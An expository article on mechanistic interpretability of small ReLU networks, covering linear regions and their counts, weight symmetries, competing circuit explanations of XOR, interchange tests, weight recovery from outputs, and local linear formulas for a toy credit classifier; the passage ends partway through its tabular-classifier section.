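# Interpreting small ReLU neural networks: decision rules from inner layers, and the limits of understanding

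## What a ReLU network computes

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes one or more numbers as input, combines them with the adjustable numbers through several rounds of multiplication and addition, and outputs one or more numbers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, one of the most common designs, also replaces every negative result with zero after each round except the last. A training procedure usually sets the adjustable numbers by changing them gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples, so a trained network comes with no explanation of how it arrives at an answer.

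Interpretability researchers try to work out such an account from a network's internals. They have only partial accounts of the largest networks, which have billions of adjustable numbers, but a person can look at every number in a network that has a few dozen or a few hundred. ReLU networks are also easier to study because the function they compute consists of flat pieces, and school algebra gives an exact formula for each piece. Small ReLU networks are therefore useful for studying what it takes to understand a network, and whether having all the facts about one is enough.

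### Neurons, patterns and regions

A ReLU network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a number called the bias. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to this sum. When the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The network's output is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, with no ReLU applied.

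Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons are enough for an example:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

The first neuron has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. The second has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. At the input (1, 0.5) both sums equal 0.5, so both neurons are on and y = 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. While both are on, ReLU leaves their sums unchanged, so y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

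An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and its local linear formula is the single weighted sum plus constant that holds inside it. Here the first neuron switches between on and off at the line x₁ = x₂, and the second at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The lines cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges.

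| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Local linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right wedge: x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| on | off | bottom wedge: x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | y = 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| off | on | top wedge: x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | y = 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| off | off | left wedge: x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | y = 0 |

Neighbouring formulas give the same value on the border between their regions, so the graph of y has creases but no jumps. For instance, the right and bottom formulas differ by x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is zero where their wedges meet.

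We can also easily calculate how far from an input its local formula holds. The distance from an input to the line where a neuron switches is the absolute value of the neuron's sum divided by the length of its weight vector. At (1, 0.5) that distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, for both neurons, so y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 holds for every input within that distance of the point.

The network can be used as a classifier if we take the answer to be "yes" when y > 0 and "no" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes. In the example it consists of two half-lines that start at (0.5, 0.5). One runs down and to the left along x₁ = x₂, between the bottom wedge, where y is positive, and the left wedge, where it is zero. The other runs up and to the right along x₂ = (x₁ + 1)/3, through the middle of the right wedge, where no neuron switches. Decision boundaries of ReLU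 networks always consist of flat pieces (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026, *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*), but these need not lie on the borders of regions. The answer also stays the same across many borders. For example, going from the left wedge to the top one changes the formula, but the answer is still "no".

### Several layers

With more layers the bookkeeping is easier in matrices. Let Wₖ hold the weights of layer k and bₖ its biases. For a given activation pattern, let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of that layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Inside the region, multiplying by Dₖ has the same effect as applying ReLU. For two hidden layers this gives

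y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and, multiplied out, y = Ax + c with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each additional layer adds a D and a W to the product. The example has one hidden layer, so A = W₂D₁W₁, where W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and W₂ is (2, −1). With both neurons on, A = (1, −3) and c = 1. With the second neuron off, the second diagonal entry of D₁ is 0, so A = (2, −2) and c = 0, as in the table. The network is non-linear only because the D matrices change from region to region.

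Unlike a first-layer neuron, a neuron in the second layer switches along a bent line. Suppose we add the neuron g = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ − 1) to the example. In the bottom wedge, the sum inside the ReLU is 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, which is zero on the line x₂ = x₁ − 0.5. In the right wedge, the sum is x₁ − 3x₂, which is zero on the line x₂ = x₁/3. The two lines meet at (0.75, 0.25), on the line where h₂ switches, and there the border of g changes slope from 1 to 1/3. In the other two wedges, the sum is at most −1, so g stays off.

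The two halves meet because the two versions of g's sum are equal on the line where h₂ switches. Huang (2026) shows in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* that when an earlier neuron switches on, the later neuron's sum changes by a multiple of the earlier neuron's own sum. In the example, g's sum changes by −1 times (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero on that line, so wherever one version of g's sum is zero on the line, the other is too. Away from the line, the added term tilts the border. A later neuron's border can bend only where an earlier neuron switches, and it is straight between those places.

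The three neurons produce six regions, since g cuts only the bottom and right wedges in two. Each region is convex because it is what remains after a series of straight cuts. If g were the output of the network, the output would be zero on four of the six regions, and these would merge into one flat piece that is not convex. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the six sets "activation regions" and use "linear regions" for the pieces left after merging, of which there would be three. Most authors use one term for both. This causes little confusion for typical weights, because most neighbouring activation patterns give different formulas.

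### How many regions there are

Each neuron is on or off, so n neurons have 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but many of them match no input. With one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the kth line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into k pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two, so the kth line adds k regions, and n lines make 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Eight neurons therefore produce only 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street shows such an arrangement, with 32 of the 37 regions in view. With d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to d. Once there are as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur.

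Adding layers can increase the number of linear pieces much faster than adding neurons to a single layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer as a fold. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) sends x and −x to the same value, so whatever the next layer computes on the positive half also appears, mirrored, on the negative half. A second fold doubles the number of copies again. For example, the function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying t twice gives a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21 pieces along a line.

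For some time, such counts were a popular explanation of why deep networks outperform shallow ones. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick found that networks have far fewer regions when their weights haven't been chosen to produce many. An earlier companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), had shown that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of the number of layers. For d inputs and N neurons, with N at least d, their bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on how steep the neurons' sums are and how spread out the biases are. Depth does not appear separately in the bound.

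The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new region begins wherever some neuron's sum crosses zero. If we plot the sum without its bias as a curve, these crossings are where the curve meets a horizontal line whose height is set by the bias. To cross that line many times, the curve must swing back and forth around it. This requires either a very steep curve that swings over a wide range or weights chosen carefully to place small swings at the height of the line, as in the folding construction. Random weights of ordinary size produce neither, so each neuron adds only a roughly constant number of borders per unit of length.

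Whether the folding construction survives a disturbance to its weights depends partly on the size of the disturbance. Hanin and Rolnick took a sawtooth network that makes 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 neurons, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, and found that most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued earlier that a small enough disturbance never reduces the number of regions, since each region has some volume. Both are right, because networks with enormous region counts fill a small but real part of the space of possible weights, and random starting weights practically never land in it.

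Training might still produce far more regions. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions ought to help. Their estimate for 96 neurons and two inputs is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, close to the 4,657 that 96 straight lines would make and far below 2⁹⁶, which is about 8 × 10²⁸. The networks started at about 4,608 regions, and training raised the number by no more than a small factor. The theorem covers only random weights. It would extend to trained weights if steepness and bias spread stayed within limits, but nothing guarantees that they do, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

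Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, repeated the exercise with a network of the same shape and up to 10,000 random points, and listed every region inside the square from −1 to 1. Before training there were about 1,151 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, the average was 4,229 for 500 points, 1,925 for 2,000 points and only 41 for 10,000 points. The 10,000-point network had failed to learn and had no usable decision boundary; its low count did not reflect a simple rule, since random labels have none. More points also mean more weight updates per pass, but this does not explain the collapse, because the 10,000-point network was already down to 41 regions after some 31,000 updates, whereas the 500-point network kept its regions through about 800,000. With 5,000 points, the count at the same stage varied with the starting weights and training algorithm (452,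 579 and 962 regions) but stayed below the starting count in each case. Qi and colleagues limit the finding to small, fully connected networks on random labels, which seems right. Their result adds to the 2019 picture by showing that the number of regions can also fall far below its starting value, and that a low number does not indicate an orderly solution.

The training method can also affect the number of regions. Wei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the previous one, added a penalty that pulls the neurons' sums towards zero early in training, which moves the borders closer to the training points. On toy problems, the exact region counts went up, and accuracy on new points was higher for most of the training. They couldn't count the regions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but accuracy there was higher early in training and about the same at the end.

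For a network with 96 neurons, the 2019 estimate gives thousands of regions with two inputs and more than 10¹³ with ten. Reading the network region by region is therefore much more practical with two inputs than with ten. Counting the regions exactly is a hard computational problem in general.

### Different weights, same function

Some of the information in a network's weights has no effect on what it computes. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so swapping h₁ and h₂ along with their output weights leaves y unchanged. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α also leaves y unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). In the example, ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂) with output weight 0.2 contributes the same amount to y as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with output weight 2. The size of a single weight is therefore not a reliable measure of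 its importance without the weights on the other side of the neuron.

The function a network computes does not even determine its number of neurons. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) enlarges a network without changing its output by either adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

Apart from such padding, are reordering and rescaling all there is? For one hidden layer they nearly are. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that arbitrarily close to any choice of weights there is one for which no other changes preserve the function. The exceptions beyond the obvious degenerate cases all come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. One of his examples has three neurons:

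ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

Reversing the sign inside every ReLU and changing the final constant to −10 leaves the function unchanged. An investigator who found the first version would report a neuron that is on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2, while one who found the second would report that the corresponding neuron is on when x₁ + x₂ is below 2. Both reports would be correct, but they describe neurons in particular networks, not the function. Deeper networks allow more ways to compute the same function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) includes a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as one with a single hidden layer.

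### What "understanding" can mean

People who say they understand a network may mean that they have an exact description of it, such as the table of four wedges, which gives the right output at every input. Decision rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the network gives this answer", can also be exact. In the example, "if h₁ is off, the answer is no" and "if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the answer is yes" are always correct, and only the right wedge also needs an inequality in x₁ and x₂. But a complete, exact description can be of little use to a reader. For the network trained on 500 random labels, it would contain about four thousand formulas.

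Others mean a short algorithm that a person can hold in mind and that gives the same outputs as the network. The ten-layer folding network has 1,024 local formulas, but "fold the interval in half ten times" replaces the whole list and explains why the pieces are where they are. The list does not state this rule, so somebody has to notice it. There may also be no short algorithm to find. For example, a network that has memorised random labels probably has no description much shorter than the labels.

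Understanding a network can also mean deducing from its weights how it will behave over a whole range of inputs, without running it on samples. An accuracy estimate deduced this way is called a mechanistic estimate. Suppose that the right answer in the example is "yes" exactly when x₁ > x₂, and that inputs are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1. The formulas show that the network errs only in the part of the right wedge above the line x₂ = (x₁ + 1)/3. This region is a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 2/3) and (1, 1). Its area is 1/12, so the accuracy is 11/12, or about 91.7%. The calculation needs an assumption about which inputs occur, and testing the network on a thousand random inputs would have given nearly the same figure with less thought. Deduction is more useful when errors are so rare that a sample of any practical size would probably contain none.

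## XOR: one small task, many explanations

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. It is a common test case because no single weighted sum of the inputs can separate the two outcomes. For any formula ax₁ + bx₂ + c, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second pair of values therefore can't both be above a threshold while the first pair are both below it. A network needs hidden neurons to compute XOR, and two are enough.

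### Two networks that agree on every binary input

The weights of the first network are chosen by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

At (0, 0), both neurons output 0, so y = 0. At (0, 1) and (1, 0), h₁ outputs 1 and h₂ outputs 0, so y = 1. At (1, 1), h₁ outputs 2 and h₂ outputs 1, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. On binary inputs, h₁ counts the ones and h₂ acts as an AND gate. h₂'s output weight of −2 cancels the count when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "at least one, but not both".

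Both neurons depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, so they switch along parallel lines, s = 0 and s = 1. These lines cut the plane into three regions instead of four. The missing activation pattern, h₁ off and h₂ on, would need s to be both below 0 and above 1.

| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Local linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s < 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s < 1 | y = x₁ + x₂ |
| on | on | s > 1 | y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

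The graph is flat at first, rises to a ridge of height 1 along s = 1, and then falls without bound. Three of the four binary inputs lie on borders between regions, and only (1, 1) lies inside one.

A second network computes XOR differently:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = g₁ + g₂

On binary inputs, g₁ is on only at (1, 0) and g₂ only at (0, 1), so this network computes "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". For all real inputs, its output is |x₁ − x₂|, which is x₁ − x₂ on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and x₂ − x₁ on the other.

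| Input | h₁ | h₂ | First network | g₁ | g₂ | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that these are different functions. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the first output minus the second is twice the distance to the nearest side of the square. The networks give the same output along all four sides, not only at the corners, and different outputs at every point inside. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", the first network outputs "yes" when the inputs add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, which covers three quarters of the square, and the second when they differ by more than 0.5, which covers one quarter. The two networks give opposite answers on half of the square.

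"Yes if exactly one input is 1" is a correct decision rule for both networks as long as the inputs are binary. It doesn't specify what either network does with an input of 0.5, and an investigator who derived the rule from only the four binary input pairs would have no grounds for extending it to other inputs. Whether this matters depends on the inputs the network will receive in use.

### How to test an explanation

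Even on the four binary inputs, the two networks use different methods to compute their answers. This raises the question of whether an investigator who examines a single trained network can always tell which method it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether a fixed behaviour has only one explanation by the standards that interpretability researchers use. They trained small multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, on logic gates such as XOR. The networks were small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

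An explanation here consists of an algorithm, which for XOR is a short sequence of logic gates, and a location, the neurons that carry each gate's result. Researchers can look for either one first, and the two strategies use different tests.

Researchers who start with the location look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest. They judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from that of the whole network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. If we keep h₁ and set h₂ to zero in the first XOR network, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The answer at (1, 1) changes to "yes", so the circuit error is 1/4.

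The circuit then needs an interpretation, a mapping that translates each neuron's output into a 0 or 1 in the algorithm. A mapping is consistent if, on every input, applying the algorithm's gate to a neuron's translated inputs gives that neuron's translated output. On binary inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so there are two places to put the threshold. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes h₁ an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the first is consistent with the output. With the second, h₁ and h₂ both translate to 0 at (0, 0) and at (0, 1), where the network gives different answers, so no gate could compute the output from them.

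Even this two-neuron circuit has four consistent interpretations, because a high output can stand for either 1 or 0, independently for each neuron. Reading a high output as 0 turns OR into NOR ("neither") and AND into NAND ("not both").

Investigators have to draw such lines in trained networks as well as in those with hand-set weights. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) reports that neurons with strictly two values were rare in trained multilayer perceptrons, especially in early layers. It also found many more neurons that behaved like a particular gate once their outputs were rounded to two values. An investigator who calls a neuron a gate is therefore usually describing a rounded version of it.

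Researchers who start with an algorithm must find where the network carries the algorithm's intermediate results. They test a proposed location with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the chosen neurons' outputs with the values those neurons produce on another input, the source. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the answers match.

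Suppose the algorithm is "OR and not AND", with AND located at h₂, and the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, OR stays at 1 and AND changes from 0 to 1, so the answer becomes "no". In the network, h₁ stays at 1 and h₂ changes from 0 to 1, so y = 1 − 2 = −1, which also means "no". The answers match for all 16 pairs of base and source, both for AND at h₂ and for OR at h₁, so the accuracy is 100%.

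The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that h₁ carries "the first without the second", as g₁ does in the other network. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the claimed variable is 0 for both inputs, so the swap should change nothing. But the swap raises h₁ from 0 to 1 and changes the answer to "yes".

### How many explanations passed

One of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 perfect circuits. Six hidden neurons have only 64 subsets, so some of these circuits must use the same hidden neurons but different connections. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

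Starting from the algorithm also gave more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues found 159 minimal mappings (those without superfluous neurons) between candidate algorithms and parts of the same network. More than one algorithm passed the interchange test, and the same algorithm could pass it in several parts of the network.

A larger hand-set example helps to explain where such numbers come from. Let a network contain all four neurons from above and average the two XOR outputs:

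y = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(g₁ + g₂)

and let the answer be "yes" when y > 0.25. Of the 16 subsets of its neurons, six are perfect circuits when the other neurons are set to zero. Any subset that contains both h₁ and h₂ works, which gives four, and so do g₁ and g₂ together, with or without h₂. Four of the six are the whole network or circuits with unnecessary neurons. But the remaining two, {h₁, h₂} and {g₁, g₂}, have no neuron in common and implement different algorithms. A raw count such as 85 can thus mix real alternatives with padded copies. The number of interpretations also grows quickly when several neurons can each be read in several ways, and some of those readings may differ only in their labels.

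Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of training, the amount of noise and the number of gates trained together, and found multiple explanations in all these settings. These remained even when the network had less slack because it had to compute several gates with the same neurons. A follow-up on small perceptrons and Boolean tasks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, found that wider hidden layers brought significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network towards few or non-overlapping connections helped only a little. The difficulty of the task mattered more. On simpler tasks, networks settled on a single causal pathway, but with more and more redundant circuits around it, so the number of perfect circuits can exceed the number of separate mechanisms.

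*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in larger networks by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different results from replacing their outputs with values from other inputs, even for the same neurons. A circuit's measured error therefore depends on how the rest of the network is removed, even before anyone interprets the circuit.

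He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found cases in which the location was unique. They studied language models completing a sentence with the right name, and looked for the smallest set of components that passes an interchange test for one variable. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting weights, they searched all 144 attention heads (components that move information between words) and found exactly one pair that passed. The smallest set in GPT-2 small, which has the same design, had three heads.

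The same team trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. With two inputs, this is XOR. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of neurons that met a 90% success rate for swaps had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This variation is between networks, whereas the 85 circuits all belong to one network. The language model result shows that a strict test, a fixed variable and a preference for small sets can single out one location, but it leaves open whether other algorithms also fit, because the variable was fixed in advance.

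### Whether several explanations are a problem

One response is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but they hold that non-uniqueness is a problem for anyone who wants to understand it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar pragmatic position, in which researchers judge their methods by progress on tasks that stand in for a final goal. It also warns against moving from "this circuit produces the behaviour" to "this is the circuit that causes the behaviour", since other circuits may produce it too.

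The warning also matters for control. In the four-neuron network, disabling h₁ would not stop the network from answering "yes", because g₁ and g₂ still produce the right answer at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An investigator might expect otherwise, since {h₁, h₂} is a perfect circuit. An explanation that predicts every ordinary output can still be wrong about what happens when somebody changes the network. The pragmatic response is therefore convincing only if the explanation has correctly predicted the effects of the kind of intervention people plan to use it for.

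He and colleagues show how to make a useful claim about a network without claiming that the explanation is unique. For example, several sets of components may satisfy the claim that some set of at most three carries a variable, but an experiment only has to find one to confirm it. The researchers established 220 of 223 such claims about circuits by intervening on running language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

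Another response is that many rival explanations are the same explanation in different forms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This would presumably merge readings of the first XOR network that differ only in whether a high output stands for 0 or 1. "OR and not AND" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are harder to merge because, although they give the same answers, their intermediate results differ, and swapping those results has different effects.

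Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. They used five language models from the Pythia family and a task in which the model continues a sequence by copying an earlier part of it. They extracted 75 circuits using inputs made of rarer or more common words and word fragments. The circuits looked different, but the connections found for one frequency range generally also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as in form.

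*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured its own set of circuits and found the opposite, that they were not functionally interchangeable. It still accepts that several explanations can satisfy the usual criteria. The two results are compatible because neither study claims that all circuits behave like its own. Anyone who finds two circuits for one behaviour has to test whether they are interchangeable, because the diagrams alone don't show this.

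A third response is to tighten the criteria. The simplest way is to keep only the smallest circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate them with a network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₆ = 0

The repeated components cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any one component from the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough to compute x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also computes x₂, and neither component does so alone, but it is larger than {v₁}. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at a circuit much larger than necessary. Choosing the circuit with the fewest components gives a unique answer in this example, but not in the four-neuron XOR network, where {h₁, h₂} and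 {g₁, g₂} are equally small.

The interchange test is stricter for that network. If OR is located at h₁, then replacing h₁'s value on (0, 1) with its value on (0, 0) should change the answer to "no". The other pair of neurons keeps it at "yes", so the test rejects a location that had zero circuit error. But the freedom to choose a mapping between the network and the algorithm weakens the test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. If different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations and then compute any intermediate result of any algorithm.

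In practice, Sutter and colleagues used such mappings to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. A perfect score is therefore evidence about the network only if the mapping is simple enough that the network does most of the computation. Simple mappings, such as one variable per neuron or per weighted sum of neurons, rest on an assumption about how networks store information. Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations with few neurons and few candidate algorithms, so they did not need complex mappings.

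It is also possible that four binary inputs constrain an explanation too little. The two hand-set networks support this objection, since a single query at (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes them. In the four-neuron network, every smaller circuit fails when tested on the whole square rather than only at its corners. The full network answers "no" only in two squares with sides of 0.25, at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The circuit {h₁, h₂} gives a different answer on one eighth of the square, {g₁, g₂} does so on five eighths, and the other three smaller circuits also differ from the full network somewhere. The stricter test therefore rules out the competing explanations but leaves nothing simpler than the full network.

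For image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that the loss can be less severe. They joined a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used a program called a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a small neighbourhood of inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs passed this check. Circuits chosen with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Checking more inputs can therefore expose bad circuits without requiring much larger ones. The guarantee covers one circuit at a time, so another equally small circuit might also pass.

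### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Under some conditions, one can recover nearly everything about a ReLU network's weights from its outputs alone. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to do this by choosing inputs and observing the outputs to locate where the output changes slope. The method recovers the weights only up to reordering and rescaling of neurons.

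For example, in the first XOR network, the slope of y along the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1) changes at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). More queries around these points show that the changes lie on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The lines give each neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. If we choose the factor so that the incoming weights are 1 and 1, the changes in slope give output weights of 1 and −2. Both neurons must be off where x₁ + x₂ is negative, because y is flat there and would have a slope if either or both were on. The outputs over the whole plane therefore determine this two-neuron network, apart from the order and scale of its neurons.

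For deeper networks, the method first separates the layers. It finds points where the slope changes, fits a flat surface to the changes around each point, and checks whether the surface stays flat far away. If so, the surface belongs to a neuron in the first layer; if it bends, it belongs to a later neuron. The method infers the weight between an earlier neuron and a later one from how much the later neuron's surface bends at the earlier neuron's border. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of networks with two.

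The guarantee requires neighbouring regions to have different formulas and the borders of connected neurons to cross. The first condition can fail when a whole layer is off, and *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) notes that there is no simple known way to check it from the weights. The theorem also excludes a small set of exceptional networks that random weights practically never produce. The second XOR network is one of them because g₁ and g₂ switch along the same line, so a method that counts one neuron per line would find one neuron instead of two. Some networks outside this set have extra symmetries, so their weights can't be recovered uniquely either.

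Recovery also depends on being allowed to choose inputs freely and on knowing what kind of system produces the outputs. He and colleagues built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in only one direction. For every input, the two systems have the same output probabilities at the moment of response, so no number of tests of those outputs can tell them apart. Recording from a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials.

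Méloux and colleagues had every weight of their XOR network from the start and still found 85 perfect circuits, because the weights do not specify which neurons to leave out or how to translate the neurons' outputs into gates. The outputs of the first hand-set network determine its weights up to order and scale, but h₁ can still be read as either a counter or an OR gate. Both readings predict the right answer for all four binary inputs and for every swap between them.

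## Tabular classifiers: one linear formula per region

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an investigator can check an explanation on all of them. Many practical classifiers work on tables, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column is a measured quantity. There are too many combinations of these quantities to try them all, but anyone with a ReLU network's weights can compute the local linear formula that gives its exact output for a case.

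### Reading one prediction

A made-up credit network shows what such a reading looks like. Let x₁ be an applicant's yearly income and x₂ the applicant's debt, both in units of $10,000:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 4)
h₃ = ReLU(2 − x₂)
y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 1

The bank approves the loan when y > 0. The neurons switch at incomes of 3 and 4 and at a debt of 2, which makes six regions.

| | Income below 3 | Income 3 to 4 | Income above 4 |
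|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 2 | y = −1 | y = 0.5x₁ − 2.5 | y = x₁ − 4.5 |
| Debt below 2 | y = 1 − x₂ | y = 0.5x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | y = x₁ − x₂ − 2.5 |

For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1.5, all three neurons are on, so the bottom right formula applies. Income adds 5 to the score, debt subtracts 1.5 and the constant subtracts 2.5. The total is 1, and the bank approves.

These contributions depend on what we choose as zero. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 2. We can write the same formula as y = (x₁ − 4) − (x₂ − 2) − 0.5, and the contributions become +1 for income, +0.5 for debt and −0.5 for the constant. The debt counted against the applicant when we compared it with having no debt, but now it counts in their favour because it is below average. Both versions are exact, so a list of contributions means little without its reference point.

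*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) automates this kind of reading with a method called ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3). Re3 runs a case through the network, records which neurons are on, and multiplies out the weights to get the local formula. The inputs are standardised, so zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation.

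Their smallest dataset is Iris, which gives the petal and sepal length and width of 150 flowers from three species. They trained on 120 flowers and tested on the other 30. One of their networks has hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons and outputs a score for each species. It has 91 weights and biases, but inside a region its calculation reduces to 15 numbers, namely four coefficients and a constant for each species.

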